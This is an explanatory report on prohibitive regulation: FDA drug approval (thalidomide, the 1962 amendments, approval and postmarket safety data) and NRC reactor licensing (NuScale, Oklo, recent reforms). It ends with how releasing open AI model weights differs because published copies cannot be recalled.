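The 1938 Act nonetheless put the burden of proof on the company. The FDA could refuse a drug if the tests failed to show that it was safe, or if there was too little information to tell. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* is therefore mistaken in saying that a reviewer at the time had to prove a drug unsafe to deny it. However, the FDA did have to act within the time allowed.

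Congress removed that time pressure in the *Drug Amendments of 1962*.

| | 1938 Act | After the 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| If the FDA misses its deadline | The company may sell the drug | The drug stays off the market |
| Time allowed | 60 days, which the FDA could extend to 180 | 180 days to approve the drug or offer a hearing, or longer if the company agrees |
| What the company must show | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
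| Main grounds for removing a drug already on sale | New evidence shows that it is unsafe | New evidence shows that it is unsafe, leaves its safety unproven, or leaves too little proof that it works |
| Where the company may appeal | A federal district court | A federal court of appeals |

The argument for requiring drugs to be effective was partly about safety. FDA Consumer's *The Story Of The Laws Behind The Labels* (1981) explains that lawmakers had come to think no drug was truly safe unless it also worked. A patient with pneumonia who takes a harmless but useless pill may die for lack of an effective one.

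The amendments also extended the company's burden of proof beyond approval. Under the 1938 Act, the FDA could remove a drug from sale for safety reasons only after finding it unsafe. After 1962, it could do so if new evidence undermined the earlier proof of safety. Companies had to keep records of patients' experience with their drugs and report to the FDA, and the cabinet secretary who oversaw the agency could suspend an approval immediately if a drug posed an imminent hazard.

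### Thalidomide under the old law

Congress passed the 1962 amendments after the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was a sedative that Germans could buy without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Managers at the FDA thought the review would be easy, so they gave it to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier.

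Kelsey and two colleagues found the long-term toxicity studies too short and the data on how the body absorbed the drug inadequate. Kelsey repeatedly asked for more data instead of formally refusing the drug. Under the practice of the time, if a reviewer told a company that its application was incomplete, the application counted as withdrawn, and a new 60-day period began when the company sent more data. Merrell's representative telephoned and visited Kelsey and complained to her superiors, because the company wanted the drug on sale by Christmas, the best season for sleeping pills.

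In December 1960 a doctor reported in the *British Medical Journal* that some long-term users of thalidomide had developed nerve damage. Kelsey began to wonder what the drug might do to a fetus. In November 1961 a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked it to an epidemic of babies born with severely shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. According to Bren, thalidomide harmed an estimated 10,000 or more children in 46 countries.

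Under the old default, a more accommodating reviewer, or one who missed a single deadline, could have let thalidomide onto the market. The FDA had seven full-time and four part-time doctors reviewing drugs in 1960, and companies had filed some 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA.

The thalidomide case is much weaker evidence for requiring proof of effectiveness. Thalidomide did help people sleep, and Kelsey kept it off the market with the safety powers of the 1938 Act. The review had not uncovered the birth defects. The delay protected Americans largely because doctors in other countries, where people were already taking the drug, noticed the defects in the meantime. If every country had waited, Kelsey's requests for absorption data might never have revealed the danger.

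The old law also exempted drugs that qualified experts were investigating, a gap that Kelsey could not close. Merrell used the exemption to hand out more than 2.5 million tablets. The company at first seemed to have supplied about 100 doctors, but it later put the number at 1,231, according to Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster*. The doctors gave the drug to nearly 20,000 patients, including several hundred pregnant women, and 17 American children were born with deformities associated with it. Some doctors had kept no records, so the FDA could not trace everyone who had the tablets.

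The 1962 amendments dealt with this by letting the FDA demand animal tests before a trial and by requiring investigators to obtain patients' consent in most cases. The FDA's present review of trials, including the clinical hold, developed from these provisions. The FDA acknowledges that the thalidomide near disaster helped to pass the bill, which had already come out of Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on the drug industry.

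### A decision today

After years of trials, a company submits a new drug application to the FDA. Reviewers check whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether the label is appropriate, and whether the factory can make the drug consistently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*.

The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, which Congress defined in 1962 as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA usually took this to mean at least two trials, because a single good result may be luck. Under the standard statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance in two independent trials.

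Reviewers then weigh the benefit against the risk for a particular group of patients. Nausea that would rule out a sleeping pill may be acceptable in a cancer drug. Reviewers also consider what other treatments are available. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) found 20 drugs that had beaten a placebo but were initially not approved because they seemed less effective than the standard treatment. Some were for serious conditions such as schizophrenia, where taking a less effective drug can do real harm.

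Companies pay fees towards the cost of FDA review, and in return the agency aims to decide on a new active ingredient within ten months, or six for a priority drug, after a 60-day check of the application. It now works to this schedule rather than the 180-day limit of 1962. Its drug centre met its goals 96 percent of the time in 2025, according to RAPS (2026), a professional society for regulatory staff. The fees pay for enough reviewers to keep to this schedule, but the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) warns that they also give the industry leverage over the agency.

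When the FDA will not approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter describing the specific deficiencies, according to the agency's public database, *Complete Response Letters*. The company can correct the problems and resubmit, withdraw, or ask for a hearing. If it loses the hearing, it has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, which must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. A company that merely reads a trial more favourably than the FDA does is therefore unlikely to win.

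The FDA used to keep most of these letters confidential. In July 2025 it released more than 200 from the previous five years. That September it added 89 for pending or withdrawn applications, the first letters of that kind to become public, according to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025). The FDA said one aim was to make companies give their investors a complete account of a refusal. Fierce Biotech (2026) reported that the agency paused publication in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company objected, then released 14 more letters in July.

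One of those 14 letters was the third refusal of a two-drug cancer treatment from Hengrui Pharma and Elevar Therapeutics. The companies may apply again, but they cannot sell the combination in the United States until it is approved.

For serious diseases, the FDA can grant accelerated approval based on an early sign that a drug is likely to help, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then confirm that patients benefit. The FDA approved aducanumab this way. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 61 percent had full approval, 19 percent had lost their approval, and the rest were unresolved. The withdrawn uses had been on the market for a median of 3.8 years, during which patients took the drugs without confirmed benefit.

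### How many applications succeed

Sacks and colleagues, who could read the FDA's internal correspondence as well as its public documents, give the most detailed account of refusals. They examined the first application for every new active ingredient between October 2000 and September 2012, leaving out applications that companies withdrew before a decision and products such as imaging dyes. The FDA approved 151 of the remaining 302 applications, or half, on the first attempt.

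Companies resubmitted 87 of the 151 failures by June 2013. The FDA approved 55 at the second attempt, 13 at the third and 3 later, which brought total approvals to 222, or 73.5 percent. For drugs that succeeded after a refusal, the median delay was 435 days. The first-time approval rate ranged from 31 percent for lung and allergy drugs to 72 percent for cancer drugs.

Many of the refusals had more to do with poor trials than with bad drugs. In 24 cases the company had not established the right dose. In 20, it had measured something that did not reliably indicate a meaningful benefit, or had measured it at the wrong time. Safety problems were about as common among drugs that were eventually approved as among those that never were, but doubts about effectiveness affected 76 percent of the drugs that were never approved and only 39 percent of those that were. In 11 cases more patients had died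 on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and the FDA approved none of those drugs during the study.

Approval on the first attempt now seems to be more common. The FDA approved 76 percent of priority applications and 68 percent of standard applications filed in fiscal 2024 in the first round, according to the agency's preliminary figures. Sacks and colleagues had earlier found rates of 68 percent for priority applications and 40 percent for standard ones, though their figures may not cover the same kinds of product. RAPS reports that 85 percent of the new drugs approved in 2025 passed on the first attempt. The comparable figure from Sacks and colleagues is 68 percent (151 of the 222 drugs in their study that were eventually approved), since both figures exclude drugs that never passed.

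Companies may have become better at preparing applications, but the FDA has also been accepting less evidence. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59 percent of approvals in 2016 rested on three or more trials. By 2024 only 6 percent did, and 69 percent rested on a single trial. A 2016 law encouraged the FDA to be more flexible, but the study cannot show that the law caused the decline. One large, careful trial can also be more convincing than three poor ones.

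### What patients find out later

A trial with a few thousand participants will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 20,000, so some dangers emerge only after a drug goes on general sale. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured how often this happens. They tracked all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with follow-up until February 2017. The earlier study also covered 222 products, but they were a different group.

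Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports that 32 percent of the products studied had at least one serious safety event after approval. The events included 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug label) and 59 safety announcements. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

These numbers do not mean that the FDA was wrong to approve a third of the drugs, because a drug with a boxed warning can still be well worth taking. The warning may tell doctors to test a patient's liver, for example. But the three withdrawals are only the clearest mistakes, and some drugs still on sale may do more harm than good without anyone having noticed.

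Events were more common among drugs that had received accelerated approval or that the FDA had approved close to its deadline. Reviewers may have rushed to meet the deadline. But difficult applications also take longer, and drugs that are hard to judge may carry more hidden risks. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others, which supports the second explanation.

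Cancer drugs with accelerated approval show a similar pattern. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 such drugs from 2011 to 2020 had a later safety action and two left the market for safety reasons. The share with a safety action is much higher than in Downing and colleagues' study, mainly because it includes ordinary additions to label warnings.

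### Two mistakes, one of them hard to see

The FDA can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good, or by refusing or delaying one that would have helped. If an approved drug damages the heart, doctors report cases, patients sue, and Congress may summon the officials responsible. But if the FDA delays a drug that prevents heart attacks, nobody can tell which of the heart attacks that happen in the meantime it would have prevented.

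The hidden losses from delay can be large. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by 435 days, the median that Sacks and colleagues found, would result in about 1,200 preventable deaths. An official who fears public blame has reason to accept that delay rather than risk approving a drug that kills 50 people.

Organised patients can make the harm caused by delay more visible. AIDS campaigners protested outside the FDA in 1988 because people were dying while they waited for treatments, and accelerated approval followed in 1992. Patients and doctors likewise lobbied for Replimune's melanoma treatment this year. People who do not yet know they will need a drug cannot campaign for it.

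Delaying a drug that works can kill patients, but the FDA has to decide before it knows which drugs work. If it had approved all 151 drugs that initially failed review in the study by Sacks and colleagues, patients would have received 71 useful drugs about 14 months earlier. They would also have received 80 drugs that had not passed by the end of the study, including the 11 with higher death rates. Some of the 80 may have been good drugs whose makers ran out of money, so we can't tell from this comparison how strict the FDA should be.

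The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the losses from the 1962 amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies had introduced roughly 40 new active ingredients a year in the decade before the amendments, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed essentially the whole drop to the law. He also looked for savings from people buying fewer useless drugs, and found little. He estimated the net loss to patients as equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their spending on prescription drugs.

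Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it fell in Europe too. The economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas addressed the second point in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. Drug research had become less productive in both countries, but the decline was steeper in the United States, so they attributed part of the American decline to regulation.

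Peltzman's count also gives the tenth antihistamine the same weight as the first treatment for a fatal disease, and patients lose nothing when an ineffective drug stays off the market. The FDA later reviewed some 3,400 products that had gone on sale between 1938 and 1962 without proof of effectiveness, and judged about 1,000 of them ineffective. That is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's finding that the 1962 amendments saved patients little money on useless drugs. The amendments probably did reduce the number of good new drugs, but by much less than the fall from 40 to 16 suggests.

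### Evidence that companies would not otherwise buy

Before 1962, there were no formal requirements for the data in a drug application, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Kelsey told Bren that Merrell's clinical reports on thalidomide were more like testimonials than the results of well-designed studies. Merrell had little reason to do better, because a rigorous trial costs a great deal and may show that the drug is useless, while a rival with a good sales force can sell its drug on anecdotes.

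Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA's veto leads companies to run more trials than they otherwise would, because the agency demands more evidence than a company would want for its own decision to launch. Companies also expect to return with other drugs, so they have reason to protect their reputation with the agency. On this view, the experiments that come before the FDA's decision are the system's main cost and also provide much of its value, because doctors, insurers and other scientists can all use the results.

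The review of older drugs supports the argument. The FDA asked the maker of several products containing citrus bioflavonoid, a plant extract, for well-controlled studies of whether they worked. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted that the company sued to claim an exemption but submitted no such studies, and that the agency withdrew approval of the company's applications. The products had been on sale for years, but no one had a strong enough reason to pay for a proper test.

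Companies also behave differently when no approval depends on what they do. Federal law requires them to publish the results of many trials within a year of completion, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for noncompliance. Narayan and colleagues found that the average time to publication for the drugs in their sample exceeded a year throughout the study period. By 2021 the FDA had sent only four notices of noncompliance and had collected no fines. This suggests that a regulator gets more evidence from a company that still needs its permission. A veto may not be the only way to get that evidence, though, because enforcing the fines might have improved compliance.

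The FDA nonetheless leaves many questions until after approval. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 88 percent of the 110 new products approved between 2009 and 2012 came with at least one requirement for further study. According to the AI Now Institute, the agency has significantly less power once a drug is on sale, and a weaker record of using it. A company loses less by finishing a study late when its drug is already on sale than when it is still waiting for approval.

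### What the bar depends on

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, at particular doses, for particular patients. This makes the decision manageable, because reviewers need to ask only whether the drug helps people with, say, severe asthma. Doctors may then prescribe it for other uses the FDA has never considered. The FDA therefore controls whether a drug may be sold much more strictly than how it is used afterwards.

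Reviewers also rely on methods they did not invent. Cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, helped develop the practice of testing drugs in phases, according to Carpenter and Ezell. Decades of research have also taught scientists which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and laboratories have standard ways to measure the damage. Without such methods, the FDA could still refuse drugs, but it would know less about which ones to refuse.

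Prescription rules control who gets a drug once it is on sale. Within two months of the 1938 Act, the FDA began to identify drugs that no label could make safe for people to take on their own, and Congress settled the distinction between prescription and over-the-counter drugs in 1951. Insurers can also limit access by restricting payment, as Medicare did for aducanumab. Doctors and companies report side effects, and if these are serious, the company can recall the drug or the FDA can withdraw its approval.

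Thalidomide shows how much these controls matter. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a severe complication of leprosy. The drug was as dangerous to a fetus as it had been in 1960, but patients now had to join a registry, and women who could become pregnant had to take a pregnancy test at least monthly. In 2001 Kelsey, still working at the FDA at 86, worried about people buying thalidomide over the internet without a doctor, a registry or a test.

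## How does nuclear licensing bar a reactor, and what has it cost?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids a company to build or run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States without a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues. The default is therefore a ban, as it is for new drugs. If the NRC finds the evidence insufficient, or never finishes its review, the company cannot build the reactor.

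American reactors have a good safety record under this system, and companies have built very few of them since the 1980s. People disagree about how much licensing contributed to either outcome.

### The standard of "adequate protection"

The NRC may license a reactor only if it will provide "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The Act leaves the Commission to decide what that requires, as the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, explains in *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018). Staff must have "reasonable assurance" that the applicant will follow the regulations and that the plant will not endanger the public. In 1988 the Commission wrote that adequate protection "is not absolute protection or zero risk."

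The burden of proof is on the applicant, as it is for a new drug. But the FDA weighs a drug's dangers against its benefits to patients, while the NRC's safety test does not count the benefit of replacing coal or gas. A company also cannot argue that adequate protection costs too much, because the D.C. Circuit ruled in 1987 that the NRC may consider cost only when it demands more safety than the Act requires. The NRC does compare a reactor with other sources of power in its environmental impact statement, which is only advisory.

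### Two routes to a licence

Under the older route, a company first obtains a construction permit, which requires only a preliminary design. It applies for an operating licence later, usually while building the plant, and must have a final design by then.

Licensing construction and operation separately lets a company start building before it has settled every detail, but it also lets the NRC refuse permission to run a plant that its owners have already paid for. If a finished plant cost $10 billion and its owners pay 8 percent interest, each year of waiting costs them about $800 million. The Shoreham plant on Long Island got its construction permit in 1973 and its full operating licence only in 1989. By then the state, which thought people could not evacuate the area in time, had agreed with the company to close it, and the plant never sold any power.

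In 1989 the NRC created a second route, the combined licence, which authorises both construction and operation. The company must supply a complete design and information about the site before it builds. The licence lists inspections and tests with their required results, and the company may not load fuel until the Commission finds that the plant has met them. A company can also ask the NRC to certify a standard design in advance, so that later applicants can use it without arguing for its safety again.

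On either route, NRC staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. They then question the company, inspect its calculations and write a safety evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that the Atomic Energy Act established, reviews the hazards and reports to the Commission, which need not follow its advice. People the plant would affect can ask for a hearing before administrative judges, but they must raise a specific dispute, called a contention, and not just a general objection to nuclear power.

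### NuScale's six years

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors in a shared pool of water. Each would produce 50 megawatts of electricity, about a twentieth of a large reactor's output. In an emergency, water would circulate through the core by natural convection, without pumps or backup generators.

NuScale began talking to the NRC in April 2008, according to McGough (2014), who testified to Congress for the company. It applied for certification on 31 December 2016, and the certification took effect on 21 February 2023, according to the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023). Certification therefore took just over six years from application, compared with between 7.5 and 9.6 years for the five earlier certifications that the Nuclear Energy Institute lists. NRC staff finished the technical review in August 2020. The remaining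 two and a half years, about 40 percent of the total, were largely taken up by rulemaking, because the NRC certifies a design by issuing a regulation. The agency published its proposed rule for comment in July 2021.

The review led NuScale to change its reactor's design. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and restrains the chain reaction. In some emergencies the water would boil, leaving the boron behind, and the steam would condense elsewhere in the vessel as nearly pure water. If that water later flowed into the core, the chain reaction could restart suddenly and damage the fuel. In June 2020 the advisory committee told the NRC that it could not reach a final conclusion on safety until this problem was resolved, according to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*. NuScale changed some of the reactor's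 automatic settings and added holes to an internal structure to keep the boron level up.

In July 2020, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards backed certification in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor*. But it warned that in some accidents the water would fall below the new holes, and that operators trying to recover could then send the weak water into the core. It left the recovery plan to whichever company applied to build a plant. A dissenting paper in the NRC's files, *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation*, argued that core damage was likely and the changes were inadequate. NuScale replied that the analysis was extremely conservative and the events highly improbable.

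Another problem concerned the steam generators, where uneven boiling can make the flow of water surge back and forth. In an early version of its application, NuScale said that a device at the mouth of each tube would prevent these surges. In a later version, it said only that the device would reduce them to acceptable limits, and in a still later one, that it would reduce the potential for them. NRC staff had relied on the stronger claims and noticed the gap only after issuing an advanced draft of their evaluation. NuScale had tested the device with water flowing steadily forward, never with surges or reverse flow.

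The NRC certified the design anyway, without resolving questions about the steam generators, the shielding in one wall and possible leaks from a gas monitoring system. Any company that applies to build the plant must resolve all three. Some committee members thought that NuScale should have finished the work on the steam generators before certification. A prohibitive rule can therefore allow partial approval, provided that another decision is required before the danger can arise.

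The NRC also waived rules that did not suit the design. For example, it agreed that six operators could run all 12 reactors from one control room, although its ordinary staffing rule did not cover more than two reactors per control room.

### Oklo's refusal

Oklo, a Californian start-up, applied in March 2020 for a combined licence to build a reactor called Aurora at the Idaho National Laboratory. Aurora would have produced about 1.5 megawatts, very little by industry standards. The NRC refused the application on 6 January 2022, almost 22 months later.

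The NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) gives the agency's reasons. Staff found large gaps in the application at the start and would normally have told Oklo to fill them before the review began. Instead, they accepted the application in June 2020 and set aside about five months to obtain the missing information. They mainly wanted Oklo to explain how it had identified the worst accident that could credibly happen, and to support its assertion that Aurora needed no specially qualified safety equipment to control the reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material.

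Oklo answered formal questions from NRC staff in October 2020, and the staff replied the next month that the answers were not detailed enough. In December, Oklo asked the NRC to pause. Oklo sent two new reports in July 2021, which staff found incomplete, and revised them in October after three public meetings. Staff concluded that the revisions added nothing of substance, so they could not set a schedule for the full review.

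When it announced the decision, the NRC (2022) wrote that it "makes no safety findings regarding the Aurora design." Aurora may have been very safe, since a reactor that small contains far less radioactive material than an ordinary one. The NRC refused the license because it had no proof that the reactor was safe, which is sufficient grounds under a prohibitive rule. If the NRC had needed to prove that Aurora was dangerous, it could not have refused the license, because it lacked the information to prove it.

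The denial was "without prejudice", so Oklo could apply again with the missing material. The NRC's *Oklo Aurora Combined License Application Idaho National Laboratory* (2022) explains that the company could also demand a hearing within 30 days if it identified specific errors in the decision. It was therefore up to Oklo to act. Its chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, told Morning Consult (2022) that he did not expect the denial to delay the first reactor by more than a few months. Oklo broke ground in Idaho on a much larger Aurora in September 2025. By then it was seeking permission from a different agency.

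The NRC also complained in its denial letter that Oklo had held only limited talks with it about these subjects before applying, whereas NuScale spent eight years in such talks. Oklo may also have contributed to its own difficulty by applying for a combined licence, which requires a complete design, rather than a construction permit, which lets a developer settle some details later.

### What licensing costs, and what it does not explain

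The NRC charges applicants for its staff's time. Its *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) reports that six completed design certifications took an average of about 179,000 staff hours. At the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, that comes to roughly $57 million each. Combined licences at eight sites averaged about 89,000 hours, or $33 million including contractors.

These fees have risen. In 2017 dollars, the 1990s certifications that the Nuclear Energy Institute lists cost $24 million to $41 million, and one completed in 2014 cost $78 million. NuScale expected to pay $67 million to $77 million, including the early talks, although the NRC had forecast $40 million for the review itself. The institute argues that NuScale's review should have cost less because its design has a third as many safety systems as a large reactor. That complaint is fair for routine questions, and the institute's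 report gives examples of staff reviewing matters that the agency had already approved, but the boron problem showed that a design with fewer systems does not necessarily need less checking.

Preparing the evidence for a reactor application costs far more than the NRC's review of it. NuScale said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. Bradford (2015), in *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews*, written for the NRC's blog, argued that most such spending goes on designing and testing a reactor, which a developer would have to do anyway. That is surely true of some of the spending, but nobody has separated the tests NuScale would have run for its own purposes from those it ran to satisfy the NRC.

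Rod Adams, who once founded a reactor company, commented on Bradford's post that the fees are hardest on developers of unfamiliar designs. He wrote that the NRC knows water-cooled reactors well, but the developer of a molten-salt reactor has to pay by the hour while its staff learn how the reactor works.

Even so, the largest costs in recent American projects came after the NRC had licensed the reactors. It issued combined licences for 14 reactors at those eight sites, but companies have finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those two, licensed in 2012, began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. In South Carolina, two utilities abandoned a similar pair of licensed reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The owners of the other ten never began serious construction, mostly because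 natural gas had become cheap and demand for electricity was growing slowly.

NuScale's first project followed a similar course. A group of public utilities based in Utah planned to build it in Idaho. Between 2018 and 2020 its expected cost rose from $3 billion to $6.1 billion, and its completion date slipped from 2026 to 2030. The group cancelled it in November 2023, nine months after the NRC certified the design, because too few towns would commit to buying the electricity. It had asked the NRC only for permission to do some early work, and nobody had started building, according to Atomic Insights' *Why did the Carbon Free Power Project get cancelled?*

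Licensing may have contributed, since a faster review would have let NuScale build before interest rates and steel prices rose. The company had also moved to a larger, 77-megawatt version, which needed its own approval. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety claims, said in 2020 that the certified design might never be used, and so far nobody has used it. The NRC approved the larger version in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application.

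### Has strict review been worth it?

The first argument for strict review is the safety record. The worst accident at an American commercial reactor, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, released little radiation and caused no confirmed deaths. The reactor was licensed and had been in commercial service for only three months. Licensing did not prevent the accident, but the heavy containment building that the rules required kept most of the radioactive material inside.

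It is hard to say how much licensing contributed to the safety record. The NRC also inspects plants after they open, and after 1979 the industry set up its own body to police operators. Serious accidents are so rare that a somewhat laxer system could have produced the same record by luck. Supporters of strict review can argue that a single bad accident could force the evacuation of a large area and would probably end public support for nuclear power.

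Critics reply that the NRC has protected people from the risks of nuclear power while they were breathing pollution from fossil fuels. Our World in Data, a research site, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths for every terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Gas causes about 3 and nuclear power 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces around 8 terawatt-hours a year. On these figures, each year of delay to one reactor causes about 200 deaths if coal fills the gap, about 20 if gas does, and almost none if wind or solar power does. Delay therefore probably did much more harm in 1980, when coal was the main alternative, than it does now. The people who die because of delay are as hard to identify as patients who die waiting for a drug.

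This argument counts against licensing only if licensing kept the reactors from being built. Costs rose steeply in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the NRC changed its requirements during construction and companies had to redo finished work. But orders had begun to collapse before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. The critics have a stronger case for that period than for the last 15 years, when companies have left most of their licences unused.

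The Nuclear Energy Institute argues more narrowly that excessive review can itself reduce safety, because staff who spend hours on minor equipment have less time for serious hazards, and delay keeps older designs in use longer. Lyman worries about inadequate review. Companies such as NuScale cite their designs' safety when they ask for smaller evacuation zones and fewer guards, so an error in reviewing the design could also weaken those defences.

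### Faster decisions since 2024

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. The act cut the hourly fee that the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors by about half from October 2025, and required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months.

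The order cannot change the Act's default rule, so a reactor remains unlawful to build if the NRC is still undecided in the nineteenth month. The order instead relies on a cap on the fees the NRC can recover, so the agency, rather than the public, is supposed to bear the cost of a late decision. Staff could still meet the deadline by quickly refusing weak applications, as they might have done with Oklo's.

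Part 53, a set of regulations for advanced reactors that Congress asked for in 2019, now gives developers an alternative to rules written for large water-cooled plants. A company using any reactor technology can show that its design limits the risk, instead of requesting an exemption from each rule that does not fit. The NRC has since proposed rewriting much of the rest of its rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes one 553-page package of these proposals as perhaps the agency's most consequential licensing reform in a generation.

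The NRC has already finalized other changes. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), hearings will begin once judges accept a contention, rather than after staff finish their review, and most should end in about a year. Opponents will get an answer sooner but may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's full evaluation.

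Decisions had begun to speed up before most of these rules existed. In December 2023 the NRC gave Kairos Power a construction permit for Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee, about two years after the company applied. In early 2026 it permitted TerraPower to build a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, also after about two years. Both companies chose the older route, so each still needs an operating licence.

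### Who else can say yes

The ban covers commercial reactors, but the Energy Department can authorise some test reactors itself. In 2025 it opened a pilot programme to do so for private developers, and Oklo joined. In June 2026 the department approved the preliminary safety analysis for Oklo's Aurora reactor (World Nuclear News, *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor*, 2026). In July it cleared another Oklo reactor, in Texas, to load fuel and start up (World Nuclear News, *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor*, 2026). Oklo says it will seek NRC licences for later commercial operation.

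A test reactor can supply the evidence that Oklo lacked in 2022. An October rule lets companies use data from such reactors when they apply for commercial licenses, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The companies must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards. Critics fear that the NRC will find it hard to reject a reactor that another part of the government has already approved. E&E News reported in July 2025 that an official from the administration's cost-cutting team had told NRC leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" such designs.

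The arrangement also revives an old worry about one agency both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission, which lost the *Calvert Cliffs* case, did both until 1975. Congress split it up so that the regulator would have no stake in the industry's growth. The Energy Department inherited the job of promoting nuclear power, and it now authorises reactors that it wants to succeed.

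Critics also doubt that the NRC can still refuse an application that the White House favours. In February 2025 the president ordered independent agencies to submit their important rules for White House review, and in June he dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause. A deadline adds to the pressure on staff, as one may have at the FDA. Defenders of the changes answer that elected officials should decide how much risk is acceptable, and that the legal standard, "adequate protection", has not changed.

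The 2025 order also told the NRC to cut the safeguards committee back to the minimum the law requires. A proposed rule announced in November 2026, open for public comment until 17 December, would concentrate the committee's reviews on new designs and other important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an investors' newsletter, counts 85 licence renewals that would no longer need the committee's review. The committee would presumably still examine a design as unusual as NuScale's. But someone must first recognise that a design raises a new problem, and in NuScale's case it was the committee that pressed the concern about boron.

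## How does publishing model weights differ from running a trial, selling a drug or building a reactor?

The FDA can stop a trial in progress or take an approved drug off the market, and the NRC can order a reactor to shut down. In each case, a company that the regulator can find still controls the product. A developer that publishes an AI model's weights gives up that control, and anyone who downloads them can change them. Evaluators also have no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. A ban in one country does not stop people from downloading a similar model made in another. In the United States, constitutional protection of free speech may also limit what a regulator can forbid.

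### Nobody can recall the copies

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 about a week before launch, saying the company needed time for more safety tests. He wrote that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). His colleague Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning retired from service (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

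A developer cannot undo a mistaken decision to publish a model's weights, but it can end a mistaken delay whenever it likes. The delay can still do permanent harm, for example to a hospital that would have used the model to find a security flaw before a criminal did.

A published model can also become more dangerous after the evaluators have finished. Its weights stay the same, but people write better software for giving it tools and guiding it through long tasks, so a model that failed a test of dangerous capabilities in 2025 may pass it in 2026. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests OpenAI ran before releasing an open-weight model. They list the simplicity of their tools as one reason they may have underestimated what the model could do. The developer of a hosted model faces the same uncertainty, but it can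 add a filter or switch the model off.

Some medical treatments are also irreversible. Regenxbio could not remove its gene therapy from the children who had received it. But the therapy does not spread beyond those children, while one person who downloads a model can pass it on to thousands of others.

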